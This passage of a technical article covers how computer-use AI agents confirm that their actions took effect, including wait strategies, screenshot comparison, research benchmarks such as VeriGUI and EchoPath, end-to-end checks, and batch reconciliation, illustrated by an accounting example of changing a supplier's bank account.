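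Xu estimates that asking a large model to look again would add about five seconds, creating a new gap nearly as long as the first. The model should therefore assess the record and the situation first, and fast code should compare the target last.

### Choosing what to wait for

After the click, the agent has to wait before it reads the result. Reading too early can cause errors in later steps. In one run that Suh and colleagues examined, a wait in the image editor GIMP was too short and the next click missed. The procedure was then one step behind, so its later actions also hit the wrong targets.

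The simplest method is a fixed delay. In the official OSWorld agent scripts, Su and colleagues found delays from 0 to 10 seconds. No single value suits every step. In their runs, the screen took 1.22 seconds to settle in the median case and 2.14 seconds on average, but 1 percent of steps took more than 15.8 seconds. If $T$ is the time the screen needs and $d$ the fixed delay, the expected cost of a step is

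$$W(d)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(d-T,\,0)\big]+c\cdot P(T>d)$$

The first term is the time wasted when the screen is ready early. The second is the penalty $c$ for reading too soon, times the probability of doing so. Suppose nine saves out of ten take one second and the tenth takes eight. With a two-second delay, the agent wastes 0.9 seconds on average and reads the screen too soon after one save in ten. With an eight-second delay, it wastes 6.3 seconds on average and never reads too soon. The short delay is better if the agent only has to look again after reading too soon, but not if the mistake can send 4,200 dollars to the wrong account.

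Another method is to wait until the screen stops changing. This adapts to slow steps, but a page can pause while loading, and an old program may show nothing while it waits for the server. Su and colleagues trained a small model to distinguish a finished screen from a pause. It reduced the share of steps based on a screen that was still changing from 9.6 to 2.6 percent. It also cut the time spent outside the agent's reasoning by a third, while the success rate stayed about the same.

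That improves general computer use, but it doesn't solve the problem with Save. In the training data, a screen counted as finished if nothing significant changed during the following second. A supplier form that stays still for three seconds and then shows an error would have counted as finished at the start of those three seconds. The model therefore learns to detect when the screen has stopped changing, which can happen before the server responds.

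The agent can instead wait for a named element, such as the text "Record updated". This ties the wait to a particular event, provided the element is the right one and wasn't there before. So the agent should also record, before it acts, whether the element is already on the screen. If "Record updated" is still showing from the previous supplier, the agent has to clear it first or wait for something else.

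Some applications also give their own signals, such as a progress bar, a busy cursor or a finished network request. These come from the program doing the work, so they are usually better than guesses based on the picture, though each has a limited meaning.

### The locked keyboard on IBM terminals

Many mainframe programs still use the screen format of the IBM 3270, a 1970s terminal that people now run as a window on an ordinary computer. When the user fills in a form and presses Enter, the terminal sends all the entries to the mainframe together. It then locks the keyboard and shows the input-inhibited indicator, an X in the bottom line, often with a clock symbol or the word "SYSTEM". The indicator normally disappears when the mainframe's reply includes an instruction to unlock the keyboard.

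An agent should send no input while the X is displayed. Depending on the terminal software, the keystrokes may be lost, or they may be stored and typed into the next screen. Waiting for the X to disappear is much better than waiting a fixed two seconds, because the agent's timing then depends on when the mainframe replies.

Still, an unlocked keyboard means only that the terminal accepts input again, not that the mainframe stored the transaction. The mainframe also unlocks the keyboard to show "Invalid bank code", to ask for confirmation, or to report that it has put the change in tonight's queue. Some programs send a screen in several parts and unlock the keyboard before the last one arrives. The user can also clear some locks with the Reset key, without a reply from the mainframe. The agent should wait until the keyboard is unlocked and the expected text appears in its usual place, and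 then test the postcondition separately.

### A two-second wait in the supplier example

Suppose the agent types 7042 and clicks Save, but the database rejects the change without a visible error. The agent has a strong postcondition to check, so it searches for the supplier again to reopen the record. The old form, with 7042 in the account field, stays on the screen until the new data loads.

The program's status line shows when the record loaded. Before searching, the agent notes this time, 10:38:51. It can then wait up to ten seconds for the load time to change. A small script reads the status line every half second, since calling the model each time would take too long.

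| Time after the search | What the screen shows | Agent with a two-second wait | Agent waiting for a new load time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Old form, 7042, loaded 10:38:51 | Starts waiting | Starts checking the status line |
| 2.0 s | The same | Takes a screenshot, reads 7042 and concludes that the save worked | Sees the old load time and keeps waiting |
| 3.1 s | Fetched record, 3318, loaded 10:42:07 | Is choosing its next click from the old screenshot | Continues checking |
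| 3.5 s | The same | Is still choosing | Sees the new load time, reads 3318 and doesn't pay |

The agent that waited two seconds chose a good postcondition but got a false confirmation because it read the number it had typed itself. If it clicks about six seconds later, comparing screens just before the click could still reveal the change. Without that comparison, the agent goes on to the invoice and pays the old account.

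If no new load time appears within ten seconds, the second agent has learned nothing about the stored number, so it should record the result as unknown and leave the invoice unpaid. Ten seconds may be too short, because some steps in Su and colleagues' runs took more than 15. A company can measure how long its program takes to reopen a record on a busy day and set the limit somewhat above the slowest normal case.

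## Telling from the screen whether an action worked

Once the right screen has loaded, the agent still has to decide whether its last action worked. Researchers have tried methods ranging from counting changed pixels to asking an AI model. Current models are fairly good at seeing what changed, but there is little evidence on how often they judge an action successful when the screen changed in the wrong way.

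### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test compares screenshots from before and after the action and passes if any pixel differs. It is fast, needs no model and catches a click that had no visible effect. But almost anything that moves on the screen will make it pass.

A better test checks only the region where the effect should appear, such as the line where the accounting program prints its messages. This excludes the taskbar clock, but the developer has to know where the program will draw the result.

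If the program provides an accessibility tree, ordinary code can read the new value there and check that it exactly matches the intended one. This avoids errors a model might make when reading a blurred picture, such as mistaking 7024 for 7042. But the check can't show whether the program has stored the number or the agent has only typed it.

The strongest test gives a model both screenshots and a description of the expected effect. The model can interpret error messages that no developer anticipated and detect unintended changes elsewhere on the form, but it can also misread the screenshots.

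| Test | A false confirmation | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixel changed | The click does nothing, but the taskbar clock moves on a minute | The save works and the form looks exactly as before |
| The relevant region changed | The Save button changes color because the pointer is resting on it | The program reports the save in the bottom line, outside the region |
| The accessibility tree shows the new value | The field contains 7042, which the agent typed but the program never saved | The program adds a space when it stores the number, so the two texts differ |
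| A model judges both images against the expected effect | The model accepts a "Record updated" message left over from the previous supplier | The model overlooks the small line that reports the save |

An agent can combine these tests. For example, if the two screenshots are identical, comparing them with a model would add no information, so the agent can skip that step.

### GPT-4 and the identical screenshots

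In 2024, Wornow and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could judge whether an action had succeeded. They showed the model each action from the same 30 web workflows they had used to test preconditions, with screenshots from before and after it. GPT-4 had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.85.

The researchers simulated failed actions by using the same screenshot for before and after, and they included three of these for every real success. With 100 successes and 300 failures, the published figures mean that GPT-4 recognized 85 of the successes, a false alarm rate of 15 percent, and wrongly confirmed four or five of the failures, a false confirmation rate of about 1.5 percent.

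The low false confirmation rate is weak evidence that GPT-4 can tell whether an action worked, because the 300 failures were of the easiest kind to detect. A program that compares pixels would have caught them all. The test included no failures where the click opened the wrong page or the program displayed an error, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 would have judged those.

The false alarm rate is more informative because it comes from real pairs of screenshots. GPT-4 failed to recognize about one successful action in seven, which is a serious problem if the agent repeats every action it can't confirm. Wornow and colleagues concluded that models of the time couldn't monitor themselves well enough for business use.

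### What newer models see between two screenshots

*Desktop-Delta Bench*, from July 2026, tests eight much newer models from different families, four proprietary and four open. Pillai and colleagues made its 2,013 test items from recordings of office work in about 15 Linux applications.

In 463 of the items, the model has to put three screenshots into chronological order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to identify it and order the other two. It isn't told which kind of item it has, so there are 12 possible answers and a random guess is right 8.3 percent of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, getting 65.1 percent of the ordinary items right and 65.7 percent of the items with an unrelated screenshot.

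Recognizing the unrelated screenshot was easier than ordering the others. When given a description of the task, Claude Opus 4.8 found the unrelated screenshot in 97.1 percent of cases but got the whole answer right in only 51.4 percent, so it ordered the remaining two little better than chance. Some models seem to have defaulted to the order in which they received the screenshots. This order accounted for 38 to 46 percent of the wrong answers from GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, although all six possible orders were equally likely to be correct.

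The other 1,550 items each contain two screenshots, one taken just before an action and one taken a second after it. The model has to identify which of five types of action occurred and give the details, such as the text typed or the keys pressed. The F1-score measures how well it recognized each type.

| Type of action | Items | Best F1-score | Best share with type and content exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
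| Click | 1,098 | 0.96 | Scored by distance |
| Drag | 172 | 0.76 | Scored by distance |
| Scroll | 33 | 0.72 | 90.9% |
| Text entry | 135 | 0.95 | 84.4% |
| Key command | 112 | 0.66 | 46.4% |

The best models clearly recognize clicks and typing well, although a program that answered "click" every time would already score 0.83 on clicks. They are weaker on drags and much weaker on key commands. The weakness on key commands is a concern because people often save with a keyboard shortcut, and a save may change very little on the screen.

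The proprietary models averaged 0.77 across the five types and the open ones 0.55, so a company that runs an open model on its own computers to keep its accounts private may get a much weaker checker.

### From recognizing an action to checking it

These scores measure how well actions were sorted into five types. An agent in live use already knows which action it requested, so the scores aren't error rates for checking whether that action worked. An F1-score of 0.76 for drags, for example, doesn't mean that the agent would misjudge a quarter of its drags.

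In other ways, the benchmark is easier than live use. All the pairs show an action with a visible effect, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model confirms an action that failed. Human reviewers removed 1,182 of the original 2,732 pairs as unclear or ambiguous, but an agent at work would have to judge many such pairs. Pillai and colleagues also allowed up to three retries per item and kept the best result, whereas an agent can't know which of its answers is best.

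An agent usually doesn't need to infer the order of its screenshots, because its software can record when it took each one. The ordering task is more relevant to stale screens, because a model that can't tell whether a document looks older or newer may fail to notice that a frozen remote session still shows an earlier state.

A more direct test would pair each action with two results, one where it worked and one where it failed but still changed the screen. For the supplier form, the model might see either "Record updated" or "Record locked by another user" on the bottom line of the screen. The share of failures the model accepted as successes would be the false confirmation rate, which a company needs to know.

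### How VeriGUI checks its previous action

Some researchers have built the check into the agent itself. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, present VeriGUI, an agent for phones that has to judge its last action before it can take another. At each step, the model produces four things in order:

1. It thinks about the current screen, the task and the result of its last action.
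2. It gives a verdict on the last action, SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE.
3. It chooses the next action.
4. It describes the effect it expects from that action.

At each step, the new screen is compared with the effect expected from the previous step. If the screen fits the prediction, the verdict is SUCCESS. Otherwise, the verdict is NO_CHANGE, even if the screen has changed in some other way.

In one example, the agent is looking up a bus route in Sydney. It taps a search result and predicts that the results will disappear and a map or route options may appear. At the next step it sees a map with route options, so it gives the verdict SUCCESS. It then taps the bus symbol and predicts a list of bus directions.

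One simple method is to have the agent write a postcondition, a prediction of what the screen should show, before it sees the result. The model then compares this prediction with the current screenshot. It doesn't receive the earlier screenshot, so it has to infer from the text of its history whether anything has changed.

The quality of the check depends on the prediction. If the agent predicts only that the account field will show 7042, a failed save will also count as SUCCESS.

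### Training on failures that never happened

Models usually learn to operate software from recordings of successful work, which contain few examples of failed actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore created their own examples by taking a recorded screen and adding a made-up history in which the agent had just performed an action that left the screen unchanged. The right response was to recognize the failure and choose a better action.

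GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, generated the mistaken actions. Thirty percent were taps slightly off target, 25 percent were the wrong type of action, 20 percent went to the wrong button or field, 15 percent were waits when the agent should have acted, and 10 percent were taps on an empty part of the screen. These simulated failures made up 30 percent of the training examples, and the rest were successful steps.

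Training then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces six answers to each example and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The total reward combines the choice of action, the predicted effect and the verdict. For the verdict, the reward is

$$R_{\text{ver}}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the verdict is correct}\\ -0.5 & \text{for a false alarm}\\ -2 & \text{for a false confirmation}\end{cases}$$

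A false confirmation costs four times as much as a false alarm, so the model should say SUCCESS only when it is fairly sure. How sure follows from the numbers. Suppose the model thinks the action worked with probability $p$. The expected reward is $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$ for saying SUCCESS and $(1-p)-0.5p=1-1.5p$ for saying NO_CHANGE. Saying SUCCESS is better if

$$3p-2>1-1.5p,\qquad\text{that is, if } p>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

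Being two-thirds sure that an action worked is enough when the action is opening a menu, but far too little when it is changing a supplier's bank details. With the other two rewards unchanged, the penalty for a false confirmation would have to be almost 150 to require the model to be 99 percent sure. The calculation covers only the verdict, and a trained model won't follow it exactly, but it shows how the penalties determine how sure the model must be before confirming that an action worked.

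### How often VeriGUI recovers

Zhang and colleagues tested recovery with more of these simulated failures. They counted how often a model repeated the failed action and how often its next action matched the correct action in the original recording. VeriGUI has versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, each based on a Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size.

| Model | Repeated the failed action | Recovered correctly |
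|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| UI-S1-7B | 20.5% | 43.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |

VeriGUI recovered more often than the other models, but only about half the time. Recovery depends on choosing the right action and placing it correctly, as well as on checking. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action least often but had the lowest recovery rate in the table. It also found the right place or text in only 30 percent of ordinary steps, so its low recovery rate may have little to do with missing failures. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the verdicts were right, which would be the most useful figure here.

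The simulated failures helped. Training the smaller model only on successful steps lowered its recovery rate from 35.0 to 29.7 percent, perhaps because the model had learned to predict success. Adding the simulated failures raised the rate to 45.5 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.1 percent. In a comparison of rewards, including the verdict increased recovery from 44.9 to 48.1 percent, and also rewarding the predicted effect brought it to 51.1 percent.

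The live tests used small web tasks from a benchmark called MiniWoB++ and phone tasks from AndroidWorld, with no simulated failures.

| Model | MiniWoB++ | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| UI-R1-3B | 33.4% | 10.9% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 35.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.0% | 14.9% |
| UI-S1-7B | 56.6% | 22.7% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 59.7% | 25.1% |

VeriGUI did much better than the models it was based on, but those had not received its training in phone tasks. It beat the best other trained model of its size by only about two to three points. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a version without the verdicts in the live tests, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from checking. The VeriGUI models are also very small by current standards, and the larger one still failed three-quarters of the AndroidWorld tasks.

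The checks don't slow the agent down much. In a sample of 50 tasks, the smaller VeriGUI took 15.3 seconds per task, compared with 12.1 for the model it was based on.

### When a failed action does change the screen

VeriGUI's training assumes that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. In support, Zhang and colleagues cite a study of phone agents in which 72.3 percent of failed tasks timed out after the agent repeated actions that had no effect. Dong and colleagues' benchmark audit also found many such loops, so this kind of failure is common.

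But a figure about how tasks ended doesn't show what each wrong action did. An agent may tap the wrong button, open the wrong page, and spend the rest of the run tapping things that don't respond. The task would count as a timeout even though the tap that caused the failure changed the whole screen.

VeriGUI's training examples show an unchanged screen even after two kinds of simulated mistake that could change it in a real app. One in five of the simulated mistakes is an action on the wrong button or field, which in a real app would often open something. Another quarter use the wrong type of action, such as a long press instead of a tap. In one of the flaky tests that Romano and colleagues examined, a long press instead of a tap opened a menu with the option "Remove".

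As a result, the simulated failures leave out the cases the model is most likely to misjudge, in which the action brings up an error message or the wrong page. If the accounting program responds to Save with "Record locked by another user", the correct verdict under VeriGUI's rule is NO_CHANGE, because the screen doesn't match the prediction. The model may well get this right, but its training gives no particular reason to expect that. The label is also misleading, since an agent that treats the click as having had no effect will probably click Save again.

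The opposite problem arises when a successful action leaves the screen unchanged. If VeriGUI predicts a confirmation message and the old program saves without showing one, VeriGUI will wrongly report that the save failed.

The recovery test uses the same kind of simulated failures, so it can't reveal either problem. Only the live tests include failures that change the screen, and their results aren't broken down by type of failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't covered unintended navigation, partly completed changes or crashes.

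### Marking what changed before judging it

VeriGUI's model judges a single screenshot. On a large desktop screen, the evidence that an action worked may be as small as a text cursor, or the action may change a dozen places at once. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates finding the changes from judging them.

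Ordinary code first compares the screenshots from before and after the action pixel by pixel. It merges neighboring differences into regions and draws a numbered red box around each region in both screenshots. It also marks where the agent clicked. A model then describes the change in each box and labels it as relevant or noise. At this stage, the model is given the coordinates of the click but not the reason for it.

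The code removes the boxes labeled as noise. The model receives the purpose of the action only after this step, and then uses the descriptions and both pictures to decide whether the action succeeded. In one example, the agent clicks "By date" in Chrome's browsing history, and the code finds five changed regions. The mouse pointer has moved, the web address is different, "By date" is now selected, and the message in the middle of the page has changed. The fifth region is the taskbar clock, which the model discards.

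People checked the verdicts by hand for one model, GUI-Owl-32B, on OSWorld-Verified. The usual method, which asks for a verdict in one step, was right 80.39 percent of the time, and the new method 87.50 percent. Each method was judged on the steps of its own runs, so the cases weren't exactly the same. The figures also don't separate false confirmations from false alarms.

Better verdicts helped agents complete more tasks. Across four models, the method raised the share of completed tasks by an average of 5.94 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified and 4.95 points on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. All four models improved on both benchmarks. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of them on OSWorld-Verified, went from 52.36 to 59.74 percent there. Tasks took 13 to 16 percent longer on average, because the extra model call added more time than the agents saved by taking fewer steps.

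Ma and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method to see which mattered.

| Version, with GUI-Owl-32B on OSWorld-Verified | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Verdict in one step | 37.86% |
| Boxes, but verdict in one step | 38.13% |
| Two steps, without boxes | 42.11% |
| Two steps and boxes | 44.83% |
| The same, but the model knows the purpose from the start | 43.45% |
| The same as the full method, but the final verdict uses only the written descriptions | 34.25% |

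The boxes alone added almost nothing. Most of the gain came from having the model describe the changes before judging them, and the boxes made this step more effective. Hiding the purpose during the description helped a little, which fits Suh and colleagues' suspicion that a model may report what it expects to see. Removing the pictures from the final step gave worse results than the old method, evidently because a written list of changes leaves out too much.

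### Mistakes that remain after the changes are found

The examples in the paper show both kinds of error. In one, an agent had to make the "2" in "H2O" a subscript and clicked next to it. The only visible effect was a small text cursor. The one-step method missed the cursor and rejected the click four times, so the agent kept clicking and the task failed. With the new method, the agent noticed the cursor and finished the task.

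In a spreadsheet task, the agent entered a course in the correct cell but deleted the contents of other cells. The one-step method checked the target cell and accepted the result. The new method detected the missing text, and the agent undid the edit and tried again. A test that reads only the target cell from an accessibility tree would also have accepted the faulty edit.

The new method reduced errors in identifying changes much more than errors in interpreting them. Ma and colleagues attributed 14 failed tasks to missed or misread changes, down from 43, and 13 to wrong conclusions from correctly identified changes, down from 18. In a separate example of a wrong conclusion, an agent had to export a picture as "export.jpg" but produced "export.jpg.jpg". The model detected the doubled ending but attributed it to the system, treated it as harmless, and confirmed the action.

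Another weakness is that the instructions allow the model to assume a click worked even if nothing visible changed, because some correct clicks have no visible effect, such as picking a color before drawing. This prevents some false alarms and is harmless for a color, because the next line drawn will reveal a mistake. But if a click on Save fails and the model assumes it worked, the payment could go to the supplier's old account.

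### Four outcomes instead of two

Having to choose between success and failure also forces the model to decide too early. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) turns successful runs into procedures that an agent can repeat. Its model compares the screenshots before and after a step with the expected outcome, and gives one of four verdicts.

| Outcome | When the model should choose it | A possible case in the supplier task |
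|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The expected outcome is visible, or other evidence proves it | The reopened record shows 7042 |
| Progressed | The outcome isn't fully visible, but the program has moved toward it | A dialog asks the user to confirm the new bank details |
| Pending | The program still seems to be working and nothing is clearly blocking it | A busy cursor is showing after Save |
| Blocked | The screen is unchanged, the wrong window is in the way, or an error appears | The program reports that another user has locked the record |

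"Pending" serves the same purpose as "unknown" in a postcondition check and lets the agent look again later. Without "progressed," an agent that can choose only between success and failure might mistake the confirmation dialog for a completed save, or click Save again behind it.

EchoPath also accepts evidence from outside the screenshot, such as a record that a download has finished. It tells the model not to infer success from assumed keyboard focus or a running program. When text must be exact, the model must look for extra characters and signs of unsaved changes, which might have caught "export.jpg.jpg".

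The rule for unchanged screens is less convincing. EchoPath classifies them as blocked, so a save that works without a visible sign would cause a false alarm. A slow save can also leave the screen unchanged for several seconds, and the model then has no clear rule for choosing between "pending" and "blocked". For an old accounting program, it would be safer to choose "pending" until a time limit runs out, and to add a separate outcome for cases still unclear after that.

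The four outcomes are a sensible design, but their accuracy is still unknown because Zhao and colleagues didn't test this part of EchoPath separately. With one of the models they used, the whole system completed 91.2 percent of 159 tasks that it had already done once, but this doesn't show how often its step verdicts were right.

### Effects that are never drawn

All these methods depend on the program drawing something different when the action fails. The rule for updating probabilities shows what happens when it doesn't. If $o$ is the picture after the action, then

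$$\frac{P(\text{worked}\mid o)}{P(\text{failed}\mid o)}=\frac{P(o\mid\text{worked})}{P(o\mid\text{failed})}\times\frac{P(\text{worked})}{P(\text{failed})}$$

Suppose 98 of every 100 saves in the accounting program work. The odds that a save worked are then 49 to 1 before the agent looks at the screen. If the form shows 7042 after every save, successful or not, seeing that number doesn't change the odds. A model that always answers "the save worked" will be right 98 percent of the time but miss every failure.

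Suppose 2 percent of saves fail, and the program shows "Record updated" after 99 percent of successful saves but also after 20 percent of failed ones, because it sometimes prints the message before the server has answered. Seeing the message lowers the chance that the save failed from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent. A better model can't reduce it further from this message alone, because the program shows the same message after some failed saves.

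Some effects don't appear on the screen because the program hides them or because they haven't happened yet. After an agent enters a new password, the field may show the same row of dots whether or not the password has a typing error. If the program holds a new account number for a nightly run, a screenshot taken that afternoon can't show whether the run will accept it.

The agent can sometimes get the program to display the missing information, for example by reopening the supplier record. This doesn't work when the effect is in another organization's system. The accounting program can show that it sent a $4,200 payment to the bank, but if the bank never reports back, no screen in the program will show whether the money reached the supplier.

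## Confirming the effect through a second channel

If the program's own screens can't show whether a change took effect, the agent needs evidence from another source. A query to the accounting database can show the stored account number, and a bank statement can show that 4,200 dollars left the company. For a machine, a sensor can provide this evidence. These second channels differ a lot in speed and cost, and some depend on the screen more than they appear to.

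### Why another route is stronger

A check of the screen and a query to the database usually fail for different reasons. The supplier form may show 7042 only because the agent has just typed it, or because the remote session has frozen. Neither affects what the query returns. The query can also be wrong, for example if it reads an old copy of the data, but a frozen window doesn't make that more likely.

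Suppose again that 2 percent of saves fail and that the program shows "Record updated" after 20 percent of the failures. In 10,000 saves, 200 fail, and the program shows the message for 40 of them. The value of a second check depends on how many of these 40 failures it also misses.

| Second check | Failures it wrongly confirms, out of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Another look at the same message | 40 |
| Another screen, which reads the same outdated copy a quarter of the time | 10 |
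| A query that wrongly confirms 1 percent of failures, whatever the message | 0.4 on average |

In symbols, if $A$ and $B$ are the events that the two checks confirm the save,

$$P(A\text{ and }B\mid\text{failed})=P(A\mid\text{failed})\times P(B\mid\text{failed},A)$$

The last factor matters most because a check that is accurate on average can still add little if it is wrong in the same cases as the screen.

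*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence on 120 finished desktop tasks that people had also judged. An AI model judged each task from the screenshots and the record of the agent's actions, while a program checked the application's state through sources such as databases, saved files and the browser's debugging interface. Both used the same checklist. The program agreed with people on 113 tasks and the model on 95. Some of the agent's mistakes were tiny on screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells.

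The program had an advantage because the researchers had refined its checks for each application. Their software also tried to save the agent's work before checking it, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method detects a forgotten save.

### The end-to-end argument

The reasoning behind such checks long predates AI agents. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered how to move a file from computer A's disk to computer B's without damage. Software on A reads the file and sends it over a network in packets, and software on B writes it to disk. The disk may return wrong data, a program may copy a block incorrectly, the hardware may make a brief error, the network may lose or change a packet, and either computer may crash halfway.

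Saltzer and colleagues prefer checking a file transfer from A to B at the end to making every step more reliable. A checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, is stored with the original. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums match, the transfer is complete; otherwise, A can start again. B has to read from the disk because a checksum of the data as it arrived would miss an error in writing it.

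Even a perfect network would remove only one of the five threats, so the file transfer program would still need the final check. More generally, the end-to-end argument is that a network can't provide some functions completely and correctly without the help of the application at the endpoints. Safeguards between the endpoints can improve performance but can't replace the final check.

A fault at M.I.T. shows what can happen without a separate confirmation. The network verified a checksum each time data passed from one gateway computer to the next, and programmers assumed this made transmission reliable. But about once in every million bytes, one gateway swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no checksum protected them. The fault damaged an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

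An agent's click on Save passes through the remote desktop, the accounting program and the server. A "success" result from the clicking tool covers only one part of that path. An end-to-end check reads the account number back from the system of record and compares it with the number in the instructions. Comparing it with the number the agent remembers typing would miss a mistake the agent made in reading the instructions.

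Saltzer and colleagues make a related point about delivery receipts on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The network acknowledged every delivered message, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the program on that computer could confirm that. A "Record updated" message may likewise confirm only that the software received the request. The endpoint also depends on the effect. It is the company's database for the new bank details and the supplier's bank account for the payment.

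Checks along the way still save time. If a network loses one message in 100, the chance that $n$ messages all arrive is $0.99^n$, or 37 percent for 100 messages. The same is true of an agent completing 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time, so with only a final check it would have to redo most long tasks. An agent also can't safely repeat some steps, such as paying an invoice, the way A can resend a file.

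### Channels around an old accounting program

Most old systems have several possible second channels, even without a programming interface. The table lists them from least to most independent of the form where the agent typed the number. The order is a judgment about a typical accounting program, and the delays are rough estimates.

| Channel | Delay | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
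| Leaving and reopening the record | Seconds | A few clicks | The program may show a copy from memory |
| Searching from another screen | Seconds | A few clicks | Both screens may use the same copy, or the search list may be out of date |
| Logging in again | About a minute | A second session or a restart | The server may keep its own copy, and the change may still be waiting for the nightly run |
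| Confirmation email | Minutes | Access to a mailbox | The server may send it when it accepts the request, before storing anything |
| Printed or exported report | Minutes to a day | Someone has to set it up and read it correctly | It may use yesterday's data or leave out records through a filter |
| Audit log | Seconds to minutes | Special permission | It may omit some fields, or list a change that the database later undid |
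| Read-only database query | Seconds | Permission, and knowledge of the tables | It may read a delayed copy or the wrong table |
| The other party's records | Hours to days | Cooperation from a bank or supplier | It covers only what reached the other party, and often comes too late to prevent a loss |

Reopening the record is the weakest of these checks, but it can still be well worth doing. The completion verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is itself an AI agent. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the actions, then looks at earlier screenshots if necessary. It inspects the computer itself, by clicking through programs or running commands and code, only if the screenshots and summary don't settle the question.

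On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full verifier agreed with the benchmark's own scripts 83.1 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 78.5 percent without any live inspection. It was 79.4 percent with commands and code but no clicking, and 82.0 percent with clicking alone. Most of the gain therefore came from checking through the screen, which took about 20 steps per verdict, compared with seven for commands and code. The scripts were sometimes wrong, and the full verifier agreed with human judges 92.9 percent of the time.

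Many old accounting programs collect changes during the day and post them to the permanent records in an overnight batch. Until the batch runs, the reopened supplier record may show 7042 from the list of waiting changes while the payment program still uses 3318. The agent should check in the afternoon that the change is on the list, and the next morning that the permanent record contains it. The invoice has to wait until the second check succeeds.

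Companies often run reports on a copy of the database so that long queries don't slow down the original, but the copy can lag behind. If it is ten minutes behind, a query made just after a successful save returns the old number, 3318, and raises a false alarm. The copy can also give a false confirmation, because it keeps showing 7042 for ten minutes after another process changes the number back to 3318. The checking script should read the time of the copy's last update and wait until it is later than the save.

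The contents of an exported report need checking too. *CLI-Anything* (2026) notes that when a command produces a file, an exit code of 0 is weak evidence of success. Opening the file and checking that it has the expected structure or content is a stronger test. In the supplier report, the agent would look for the right supplier, the new account number and a date after the change.

### Reconciling a batch

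Checking records one at a time is slow when an agent pays 200 invoices in a single run. Accountants reconcile such a batch by comparing a list of what should have happened with a list of what did. An agent, or preferably an ordinary script, can do the same:

1. Before the run, save the invoice number, account number and amount of every payment due. Take them from the approved invoices, since the agent's own log would repeat its mistakes.
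2. After the program has posted the payments, export the list for that run.
3. Compare the number of payments and the total amount.
4. Match the two lists line by line.

Suppose the company expects 200 payments totaling $386,450, but the program has posted 199 totaling $382,250. The difference suggests that one payment of $4,200 is missing, but the totals don't show which one, because several invoices may be for that amount. Matching payments to invoices by number shows that the missing payment is for invoice 1041. Someone has to check the lists of rejected and waiting items before sending the money again, because the payment may still be waiting for approval.

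Counts and totals can match even when some payments are wrong. For example, if the program skips invoice 1041 and pays invoice 1077 twice, and each invoice is for 4,200 dollars, the number of payments and the total paid will still be correct.

| | Expected | Posted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 200 | 200 |
| Total amount | $386,450 | $386,450 |
| Payments for invoice 1041 | 1 | 0 |
| Payments for invoice 1077 | 1 | 2 |
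| Sum of the invoice numbers (1000 to 1199) | 219,900 | 219,936 |

The two errors cancel in both the count and the amount, but they change the sum of the invoice numbers, which accountants call a hash total. This sum means nothing in itself, but a mismatch shows that something is wrong. The check is useful when an old program prints only totals, though it would miss a payment that has the right invoice number and goes to the old bank account.

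A line-by-line comparison catches both problems. If $E$ is the expected list and $P$ the posted one, with an invoice number, account number and amount in every entry, the script calculates

$$\text{missing}=E\setminus P,\qquad\text{unexpected}=P\setminus E$$

The comparison has to count repeated entries separately, or it will miss the duplicate payment. Both results should be empty. For 200 payments this takes a computer a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to compare only the totals if the full lists are available.

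Even a simple count would have exposed the reports missing from the laboratory-portal study. A count also revealed a failure in an example from *StateAct*, where an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloaded file contained all 14, so checking it would have falsely confirmed the import, but a separate check of the calendar's own storage found only eight.

### Acting on the screen and reading elsewhere

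An agent can use the screen to make a change and another route to read the result. UFO², a Windows system that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, was an early design that mixed routes. It used screenshots alongside the accessibility tree, and in Microsoft Office it could replace some clicks with 12 commands the researchers had written, such as selecting a paragraph or saving a file in another format. If a command failed, the agent went back to clicking. The commands were for carrying out actions, so their benefit is little evidence that a second route helps with checking.

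A newer Microsoft system, described in *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the model more choice. It can work through code and commands, the accessibility tree, or the screen, and switch between them during a task. After an action through the accessibility tree, the software normally returns a list of what changed. If the software may have sent input but can't determine the result, it reports the effect as unknown. In one run, the list left out a value the agent had entered, but the agent found it in a screenshot and then continued through the accessibility tree.

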